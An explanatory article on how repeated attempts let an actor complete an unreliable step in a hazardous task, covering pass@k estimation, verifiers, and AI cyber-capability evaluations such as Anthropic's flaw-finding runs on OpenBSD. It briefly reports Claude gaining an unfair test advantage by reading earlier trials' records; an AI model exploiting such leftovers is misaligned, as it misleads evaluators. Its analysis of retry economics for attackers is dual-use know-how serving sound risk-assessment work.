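# When repeated attempts make up for an unreliable step in a hazardous task

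## What counts as an attempt at an unreliable step?

A hazardous task, such as breaking into a company's network or making a weapon, is one that would enable serious harm if completed. Most such tasks have several steps, and a person or an AI system may be good at some and bad at others. An unreliable step is one that the actor usually fails but occasionally gets right. Repeated attempts can make up for this, because an actor who fails 49 times and succeeds on the fiftieth try has still completed the step. This matters for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, because testers mostly report how often a model succeeds, and a low success rate looks reassuring.

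Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives an example from the company's tests of AI cyber capability. An unnamed state-of-the-art model solved one security exercise, about a misused encryption scheme, in 1.7% of runs, or roughly 1 in 60. An attacker may need only one success, so the protection from a 98% failure rate depends on how many runs the attacker can make, which the success rate doesn't measure. Irregular argues that such an exercise "should be treated as practically solved" because the runs were cheap. That judgement fits an attacker who can repeat the exercise at will, but Irregular accepts that it fits badly where the first failure sets off an alarm.

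A step is a part of a hazardous task that must succeed for the task to be completed, and the skill it requires is a subskill. For example, an intruder who gets into a network but cannot reach the machine that holds the records leaves with nothing. If an actor can never do one of the steps, that weak subskill prevents them from completing the task, however strong their other subskills are. The case for treating a weak subskill as a barrier is much weaker if the actor rarely succeeds at the step but sometimes does.

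### "Never" and "rarely"

A step that rarely succeeds has a per-attempt success rate, *p*, that is small but above zero, so every further attempt adds some chance of success. If the step never succeeds, *p* is zero and repeating it doesn't help. Irregular therefore argues for treating a rise from 0% to 1% as a major change, even though the two rates are close. A task that a model cannot solve at all marks a real limit of its capability, however little each run costs, whereas at 1% the question is whether the actor can pay for enough attempts.

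It is hard to tell by testing whether a model succeeds rarely or never. A model that succeeds once in 60 attempts on average would fail every attempt in about 36% of 60-attempt tests, so a result of "0 out of 60" is compatible with either. Irregular therefore wants evaluators who report an unsolved task to state how much they spent on it before they stopped.

A zero can also come from a faulty test. Anthropic warns in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that when a leading model fails all of 100 tries at a task, the usual cause is a broken task. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after staff repaired the grading and the task descriptions and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools. The warning is about product testing in general, and a zero may be better evidence that a model can't do the task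 when a security firm has made the exercise hard on purpose.

Some failures persist even when the test limits are looser. In the fraud and cybersecurity trials of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often ran out of its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt. A larger budget did not raise its success rate.

### Why the same model fails and then succeeds

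A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

In theory, operators can remove the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. A request shares the hardware with other users' requests, and their number changes the order in which the machine adds rounded numbers. This changes the sums slightly, which is enough to reverse the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

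A single token can decide whether an attempt succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several AI agents (models that use tools over many turns) ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a mid-sized model produced the same first 93 tokens both times. At the 94th, it turned to searching for a piece of code in one run and to checking the source more generally in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Small differences like this can have a large combined effect. One of the agents solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

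More capable models' results also vary between attempts. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had three fresh attempts at each of 29 game tasks. It solved 18 at least once but only 10 all three times.

A human test-taker who has failed the same problem ten times has had ten chances to learn it, so the tenth failure is strong evidence of a missing skill. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) point out in *Functional Thought Experiments* that people learn, tire and grow familiar with the procedure, so one person's attempts are not independent.

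*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews meta-analyses in which people who retook an identical ability test gained around 0.4 of a standard deviation on average, and people who took a parallel version gained a little over 0.2. The leading explanation is that people remember which strategies worked. In a meta-analysis by Scharfen and colleagues, discussed in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, the gains levelled off at about the third test.

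Test theory needs independent repetitions, and its founders had to imagine them. Borsboom and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Lord and Novick used in 1968. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, "washes" his brain, asks again, and repeats this until the share of favourable answers settles. No person can take such a test, but a freshly restarted language model comes close, since its tenth attempt starts from the same state as its first, with no memory of the previous nine.

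The comparison holds only if the restart is complete. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes variation between runs of a model to sampling, rounding and unannounced model updates, rather than the mood or fatigue that affects a human respondent. It advises using separate sessions so that no chat history carries over. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading records left by earlier trials. Leftovers can also cause failures. If several trials fail because the same machine runs short of memory, they count as one piece of evidence about the model, not several.

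With those precautions, a string of failures by a model gives an estimate of *p* and little else. It does not show that the skill is missing, though it might for a student.

### Where an attempt begins and ends

An attempt is one try at a step or a whole task, from a starting point to a success or a failure. A meaningful count of attempts needs a rule for where each one starts and ends. A campaign is all the attempts one actor makes towards the same goal.

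*ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, sets unusually exact rules for what counts as an attempt in its tests. Each attempt resets both the environment and the agent's history, and nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the next. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. If the computing infrastructure breaks down, the attempt does not count as a failure, and the testers may replace it with another under the same settings.

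The definition of an attempt should include its budget, because an attempt that is too slow for the budget counts as a failure. In Anthropic's experiments with a benchmark of command-line tasks, success rates differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources. Two success rates measured under different budgets therefore describe different kinds of attempt.

Evaluators summarise attempts with two measures. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved when each gets one attempt. Most papers on AI agents compute it from a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend averaging over several runs, because the same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points between runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for security weaknesses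 in mobile apps, shows how much the two measures can differ after a single repetition. Its testers ran every configuration twice. The agents succeeded at least once in 77 configurations, but in 30 of these they succeeded only once. If the testers had stopped after the first round, they would have counted 63 successes and missed the other 14.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the success among the failures. In a test, the evaluator's grading software does this. Outside a test, the actor needs a verifier, which is any means by which the person or system retrying can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The agent's own report is not always enough. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports that a flight is booked, but only the airline's database can show whether the reservation exists. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity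 Agents* that computer intrusion often has a strong built-in verifier, because an intruder can see immediately whether an attempt has gained access.

### Three ways to try again

The simplest way to repeat an attempt is to begin again from the same start. The agent's memory is empty, the conditions are unchanged, and *p* is the same for every attempt. The *ThunderSync* protocol prescribes this method, and a pass@k figure obtained under such rules measures the effect of repetition alone.

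An actor can also revise its approach after a failure. Wei and colleagues treat this separately from plain repetition: the model reads the record of its last failed attempt and changes its instructions before starting over. *p* can then rise or fall between attempts. They also observe that an agent working within one long attempt sometimes gets stuck and repeats the same command, so starting over may be more useful than continuing. Revision also requires more from the verifier, because knowing why an attempt failed is more useful than knowing only that it failed.

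The remaining way to retry is to move to another target. Irregular describes attackers with limited means who target many systems at once and do not care which one they breach. Every system they try is part of one campaign, and a failure against one makes the others no harder to breach unless their defenders share warnings. An attacker who wants one particular ministry's files cannot retry this way. Changing targets also changes *p*, because some systems are easier to breach than others.

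### Failures that leave no trace, and failures that do

An attempt is resettable if its failure leaves the starting conditions unchanged. For example, someone guessing the password to a protected file on their laptop can keep trying for as long as they have time and patience, because a wrong guess doesn't change the file. An attempt is state-changing if its failure alters the conditions for the next one, for instance by locking an account or alerting a defender. If the same person guesses at an online login that locks the account after a few wrong passwords, each guess is as likely to be right as it was with the file, but each failure leaves them fewer guesses.

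Wei and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "non-stateful" and "stateful". They count a target with many identical duplicates as non-stateful, or resettable, because an actor who spoils one copy can turn to the next. Their model allows exactly one attempt in stateful settings. This is stricter than the login, which tolerates a few errors, and is best read as the limiting case in which any failure ends the campaign.

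Some real intrusions can be retried after a failure, and others cannot. Irregular notes that a failed cyberattack, unlike most failed physical attacks, can leave the target untouched and the way in still open. Against a closely watched system, however, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close that route for good. The model's *p* in a laboratory exercise may be the same in both cases, but its failures give the closely watched system more protection.

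Retries overcome an unreliable step, then, only when four conditions hold together:

- The per-attempt success rate is above zero.
- The actor has a way to recognise a success.
- The actor can afford the attempts, in time as well as in money.
- The failures along the way do not stop the campaign.

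## How does the chance of one success grow with more attempts?

If an actor succeeds at a step with probability *p* on each attempt, then each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is then 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. Every other outcome includes at least one success, so the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

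1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For a step with a *p* of 1%, the probability of 69 failures in a row is 0.99⁶⁹, or just under 50%. An actor who makes 69 attempts therefore has an even chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance takes 299 attempts.

The mean number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/*p*. Call this mean *M*. The actor always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they need another *M* attempts on average. So *M* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*M*, which gives *M* = 1/*p*. If *p* is 1%, the mean is 100 attempts. This is more than the 69 needed for an even chance, because a few long runs of failures raise the mean. An actor limited to 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

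| Per-attempt success rate | Mean attempts to first success | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

When *p* falls by a factor of ten, the actor needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of one success. Past failures do not make the next attempt more likely to succeed, so after 200 failures at 1%, the next attempt still has a 1% chance. These figures apply only if *p* stays the same throughout and no failure ends the campaign.

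### Why an average success rate can mislead

The formula applies to one task at a time, but evaluators usually report a success rate averaged over many tasks. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 1% on a set of tasks. If every task has a *p* of 1%, pass@100 is 63%. If one task in ten has a *p* of 10% and the rest have a *p* of zero, pass@1 is still 1%, but pass@100 is only about 10%, because a hundred attempts almost always solve the first group and never solve the rest.

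Putting an average success rate into the formula gives the right answer only when all the tasks are equally hard. Otherwise the answer is too high, because many of the successes in the average are repeat successes on easy tasks. For the software-repair agent, which solved 34.4% of its tasks per attempt, the formula gives 88% solved within five attempts, but the agent solved only 52.9%.

Some benchmarks contain many tasks with a *p* close to zero. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. If *p* is 10%, the chance of eight failures in a row is 43%, so some of the 83 tasks could have been difficult but solvable. But if *p* had been 10% for all of them, eight more runs on each would have solved about 47, whereas eight more runs with a modified agent solved seven.

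Two agents with similar averages can also gain very different amounts from retries. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of 250 security repair tasks, gave each agent four attempts per task. The four leading agents were within three percentage points of each other at pass@1. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks and on some but not all attempts at 44, for a pass@4 of 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less consistent. It solved 132 tasks every time and 66 sometimes, for a pass@4 of 79.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pass@1 was 6.6 points below GPT-6 Astra's, but its pass@4 was slightly higher, at 73.6%.

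Which version of the software around a model performs best can also depend on the number of attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared several versions on 300 question-answering tasks, with 128 runs per task. The version with the best pass@1 did not have the best pass@128. A ranking by single-attempt scores may therefore put the wrong system first for an actor who plans to retry.

An actor with one particular target faces a single task, and a benchmark average is a poor estimate of that task's *p*. In the example above, the average is 1%, but no task has a *p* of 1%.

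### Attempts that repeat the same mistake

A model that misunderstands a task on its first attempt will often misunderstand it the same way on the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured this using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's answers had been centred on the right answer to each question.

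This does not mean that one answer influenced another. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Their test used numerical estimates, so its percentages do not apply to pass-or-fail tasks, but the distinction between a repeated error and one answer influencing another still does. If a model has a fixed misconception about a task, its *p* on that task is near zero, and the independence formula correctly predicts that retries will achieve little. The prediction is wrong when *p* was measured on other tasks.

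Switching to another model helps only partly, because different models tend to make the same errors. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591 across questions. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams built from one model, but no mixture was more accurate than the best model.

Attempts at a single task stop being independent when they share a choice that could have gone differently. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), Wang, Cassano and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five plans for each of 75 programming problems and then 25 programs from each plan. The success rates for individual plans moved towards either 0% or 100%. Most of the uncertainty was about whether the plan was right rather than whether the model could carry it out.

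For example, suppose one plan in ten is right and a right plan always works. An actor who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of success if they pick a new plan each time, but a 10% chance if they pick one plan and repeat it. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success either way. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that deliberately varies the plans. It solved 77.0% of a set of competitive programming problems within 200 attempts, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repetition.

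*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, includes a rough correction for such overlap. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, then *k* attempts are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example where one task in ten has a *p* of 10% and the rest have a *p* of zero, ρ is 1/11, so 100 attempts are worth about 10 independent ones. For 10 attempts, the independence formula gives a 9.6% chance of at least one success, close to the true 10%.

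*UpSkill* calls the correction crude, and the correction can be badly wrong when there are very many attempts. It caps the effective number of attempts at 1/ρ, which is 11 in this example. This cap is roughly right if the remaining tasks are impossible. If they are only very hard, enough attempts will solve them, which the correction doesn't account for.

### Estimating pass@k from test results

An evaluator could measure pass@k by making exactly *k* attempts at each task and counting the tasks with at least one success, but the result would vary a lot from one test to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the method that is now standard. The evaluator makes a larger number of attempts, *n*, at each task and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass@k for that task is:

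1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The shortcut of putting the observed 20% success rate into the independence formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

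The shortcut gives answers that are too low on average. A small case shows this. Let the true *p* be 50%, so that the true pass@2 is 75%, and let the evaluator make just two attempts:

- A quarter of such tests produce no success, and both methods give 0%.
- Half produce one success. The shortcut gives 75%, and the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 100%.
- A quarter produce two successes, and both methods give 100%.

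Over many tests, the shortcut averages 62.5%, while the estimator averages the true value, 75%. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. An unbiased estimator allows fair comparisons between evaluators who made different numbers of attempts, though any single estimate can still be far off.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 programming problems, with 200 attempts at each. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. Three of the problems shown in the paper had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is almost 100% for the first, 84% for the second and 5% for the third. With 100 attempts, the chance for the third is still only 39%.

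They also found that the best settings depend on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature produces more varied answers. An evaluator who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore underestimate what it can do for an actor who tunes it for many.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended this to far more attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. They tested models on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults reported on GitHub. On most of these they made 10,000 independent attempts per problem. They limited SWE-bench Lite to 250 attempts per problem because each attempt required many steps.

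On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Retries could also be cheaper than a better model. With the same surrounding software, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

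Some much weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27% to 57% on one of the mathematics sets with the same increase in attempts. The grader for that set checked only the final answer, so a few of Pythia-160M's successes may have been lucky guesses.

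The Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. In theory, a language model that gives every possible text some probability will produce a correct program after enough attempts, but if *p* is one in a trillion, that would take far more attempts than an actor could make.

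### Why the average improves more slowly than each task

The results of Brown and colleagues contain a puzzle. On any one task, the chance of having failed every attempt shrinks exponentially. At a *p* of 50%, for instance, each extra attempt halves it. Averaged over many tasks, however, progress was much slower and often followed a power law. Under a power law, the unsolved share falls by a fixed factor every time the number of attempts grows tenfold. (Strictly, the law applies to the negative logarithm of the solved share, which is nearly equal to the unsolved share once most tasks are solved.)

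*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how *p* varies across tasks. After *k* attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks with a *p* well above 1/*k* and probably not solved those with a *p* well below it. The share of tasks still unsolved therefore depends on how many have a *p* below roughly 1/*k*, and it shrinks slowly if many tasks have a very low *p*.

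If the success rates of a set of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average chance of failing *k* times in a row is 1/(*k* + 1). After 9 attempts, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved, after 99 attempts 1%, and after 999 attempts 0.1%. By comparison, a single task with a *p* of 50% has only a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. The average chance of failure falls slowly because the tasks that remain tend to be the hardest.

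Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near a *p* of zero is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ for some positive *b*, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies that the density has this form near zero. The evenly spread tasks have a *b* of 1. With a *b* of 0.3, more of the tasks are very hard, and ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between low success rates and a power law.

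The Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues found that performance improved exponentially with more attempts on each problem, while the average followed a power law. Success rates also clustered near zero, as predicted.

One actor's chance of succeeding at one task depends on that task's *p* and the number of attempts, not on how slowly the benchmark average rises. If *p* is 1%, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

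### Predicting many attempts from a few

An evaluator may be able to run only 50 attempts per task but want to know what an actor could do with 1,000. Chen and colleagues' estimator can't be used for this, because it needs at least *k* attempts to estimate pass@k. The most common solution is to plot pass@k for small *k* on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show why this method often fails. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The line also assumes a power law that may hold only for large *k*, or not at all. In their tests, the method sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

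They instead estimate how *p* varies across tasks and calculate pass@k from that. They assume the success rates follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. It can place most tasks near zero, near one or in between. They choose the two numbers that best fit the successes and failures on all the tasks, then average 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the resulting curve.

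They also divide their attempts unevenly among tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. At a *k* of 1,000, the model will solve an easy task whether its *p* is 25% or 75%, but its chance of solving a hard task depends heavily on whether *p* is 0.1% or zero. In a simulation where half the tasks were impossible, spreading the attempts evenly made the predictions too optimistic, because the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

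Kazdan and colleagues tested their predictions on sets of 100 to 200 tasks for which earlier researchers had recorded 10,000 attempts each. For values of *k* up to 1,000, their method was more accurate than the straight-line method and an earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which gave estimates that were too low at large *k*. They found it hard to tell how much of the improvement on real data came from allocating attempts unevenly.

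The method has limits that matter for misuse. It applies to fresh attempts with a fixed *p*, so it does not cover an actor who learns from each failure. The true spread of success rates may also not resemble a beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues used 10,000 attempts per task as the ground truth, so they could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000. They note that AI companies need predictions for far larger numbers of attempts.

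### How far retries take a small model in 2026

A more recent paper, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), compared small models with a large one on tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a consumer device. The large one, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. Each model attempted every task 32 times, starting each time in a fresh copy of the environment, and grading software decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

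| Model | First benchmark, one attempt | First benchmark, 32 attempts | Harder benchmark, one attempt | Harder benchmark, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% | not stated |

On the first benchmark, which has 100 tasks of mixed difficulty, both small models solved more tasks with 32 attempts than GLM-5.2 did with one. The size of that lead is uncertain. In a separate check with three trials, GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7% with the same surrounding software and 84.2% with the software that suited it best. A cautious reading is that 32 attempts brought the small models about level with the large model's best single-attempt score.

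The kinds of failure also suggest that the small models were often unreliable rather than incapable. All three models commonly repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and checked their work poorly, but the small ones did so more often. Retrying helps with such errors because they don't happen on every attempt.

The gap narrowed but did not close when both models could retry. With 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 still led Tmax-9B by 8 percentage points on the first benchmark, down from 17.7 with one attempt. On the harder benchmark, Suvarna and colleagues found that more of the gap remained, and that the small models had many more tasks they never solved. The small models were also worse at recognising which of their attempts had worked, so an actor without a reliable verifier would get less from these models than the scores suggest.

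On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts and the larger GLM-5.2 in 29. An actor with Qwen3.5-9B could plausibly complete that task by trying a few dozen times. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. For that task, switching to GLM-5.2 would help far more than another 32 attempts with Qwen3.5-9B.

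## How does someone who retries know what worked?

Suppose an actor makes 100 attempts at a step and one succeeds. If the actor can't tell which one, whichever result they pick has a 1% chance of being the success. A single attempt with a *p* of 1% would have given them the same chance, so without a verifier the other 99 attempts don't improve the actor's odds.

An actor who can't tell which result is good can sometimes try each one in turn, as with a list of candidate passwords for a file on their own laptop. If each try is expensive, slow or visible to a defender, the actor needs to know which result is good before using it.

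### Quick checks and slow ones

A strong verifier shows quickly, and almost always correctly, whether an attempt worked. Wei and colleagues give the example of code-breaking, where a method is right if it turns an encrypted message into readable text. They name a strong verifier as one of two conditions that make heavy spending on retries worthwhile. The other is a financial reward, and they cite an estimate that ransomware moves over a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers.

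Other steps have only a weak or delayed check. If a substance's effect shows only in use, its maker cannot tell by looking at a batch whether it works. The maker may have an indirect test, but a batch can pass it and still fail in use.

Delay alone can stop an actor who needs 100 attempts on average, as when *p* is 1%. If the actor waits for each result before trying again, the total wait is less than two hours when each result takes a minute, but almost two years when each takes a week. The actor could make all 100 attempts at once and wait a single week, but they would then have to pay for all of them up front and couldn't use what they learned from one failure to improve the next attempt.

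### When the check makes mistakes

Most checks accept some failures. Suppose a step has a *p* of 1%, and the check accepts every success but also 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 9,900 fail. The check accepts the 100 successes and 495 of the failures, so only 100 of the 595 accepted results, about 17%, are real. With 100,000 attempts, the actor has ten times as many accepted results, but still about 17% of them are real.

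If *f* is the share of failures that the check accepts by mistake, the share of accepted results that are real is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Only a better check or a higher *p* can raise the share.

| Per-attempt success rate | Real share if the check accepts 5% of failures | If it accepts 1% | If it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
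| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The check has to be more accurate when success is rarer. A check that wrongly accepts one failure in 100 is good enough for most purposes when 10% of attempts succeed, but when only 0.1% succeed, more than nine in ten of the results it accepts are failures.

Even the 5% check is useful to an actor who can tolerate being wrong a few times. It reduces 10,000 results to 595, and the actor would have to use about six of those, on average, to find a real one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much they lose by using a false one. An actor who uses a single accepted result comes out ahead on average only if the loss from a false result is less than about a fifth of the gain from a real one.

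The opposite mistake, rejecting a real success, does less harm. If a check rejects every failure but also rejects half of the successes, the actor needs 200 attempts on average instead of 100, but can trust the result that passes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of false acceptances, using models that are now old. The models attempted a large number of small programming tasks and wrote many programs for each. Each task's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of hidden tests then showed which accepted programs were correct.

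The weaker a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the hidden tests. For some models the share was so large that even unlimited free attempts would not have made them as accurate as a single attempt by GPT-4o. This qualifies the results in which weak models catch up with strong ones by retrying. A study that uses the same tests to select and grade programs counts every false acceptance as a success.

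Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts an actor should allow before stopping. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for accepting a wrong one, and subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

Later attempts are riskier than earlier ones because the tasks left after a few attempts are mostly hard, and a program that passes the check on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. On any single task, the share of passing programs that are correct stays the same from one attempt to the next. The size of the effect varied. For the Code Llama models, false acceptances rose slowly with the number of attempts, and a low penalty left room for many more attempts. Tasks with poor tests also caused much of the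 gap between weak and strong models.

These limits apply wherever a check passes some failed attempts, but they matter less to someone with a strong verifier. Wei and colleagues, including Stroebl as joint first author, treat cyber exercises as having perfect verifiers and find large gains from retrying.

A later paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), reports that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass a fixed check more often. This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker models have more false acceptances, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose a weak model has a *p* of 1% and 5% of its failures pass, while a strong one has a *p* of 20% and 10% of its failures pass. The strong model's failures are twice as likely to pass, yet 71% of its accepted results are real, compared with 17% for the weak model. An error rate measured with one model therefore cannot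 be used for another, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* advises remeasuring it whenever the model changes.

A second check can help a great deal. In the example with a *p* of 1%, suppose a second check also accepts 5% of failures, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Real successes then make up 80% of the results that pass both checks. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, that share stays at 17%.

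AI models that judge other models' work often share mistakes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. Voting removes the judges' random errors but reinforces an error that most of them tend to make. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a plausible wrong answer, a majority of five judges accepts it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 accepts it 85% of the time.

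### A thousand runs to find one flaw

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much a strong verifier contributes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners, to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software. They gave each run a different part of the code so that it would not keep finding the same flaw as the others.

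The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found one flaw that Carlini and colleagues rate the most critical, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the main flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An actor who wanted that flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. The other findings came at no extra cost, so $20,000 overstates the price of the main flaw for an actor who could use any of them.

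One success in a thousand runs does not mean that *p* was 0.1%, because the runs covered different parts of the code and most parts presumably did not contain the flaw. A run on the right part may have had a good chance of finding it. The thousand runs were partly a search for where to look, and repeating the search could turn up the same flaw much sooner or miss it altogether.

The search depended on discarding false reports with little effort. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an existing software tool detects such errors almost perfectly when the program runs. They had earlier used an older model to produce 112 reports of this kind, which they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 proved real. They also made several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, for about $10,000 and found no false reports.

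A fresh run of the same model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important, which removed those that were valid but trivial. Staff sorted the remaining reports, and professional security testers examined the most serious ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers. The second run can make the same mistakes as the first, so the software tool and the human testers provide better evidence that a flaw is real.

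Other flaws, such as logic errors, have no automatic check. A program with a logic error runs as its code is written, but not as its designers intended. No single action is plainly forbidden, so a tool has nothing to detect. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect validation does not extend to these errors, although they judge the model good at recognising them.

Carlini and colleagues give no count of false reports for OpenBSD alone. The nearest figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of them:

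- 1,094 were real and of high or critical severity (62.4%).
- 493 were real but less severe (28.1%).
- 165 were false reports (9.4%).

The model was thus much better at distinguishing real flaws from false ones than at rating their severity. Its severity ratings had looked better in a smaller check in April, when testers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the May sample, exact agreement cannot have exceeded 62.4%, because the model had rated all of those flaws high or critical.

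People had examined fewer than 30% of the 6,202 reports by then. Anthropic concludes that verifying, reporting and repairing flaws now limits progress more than finding them. Someone who can produce attempts faster than they can check them gains little from producing more.

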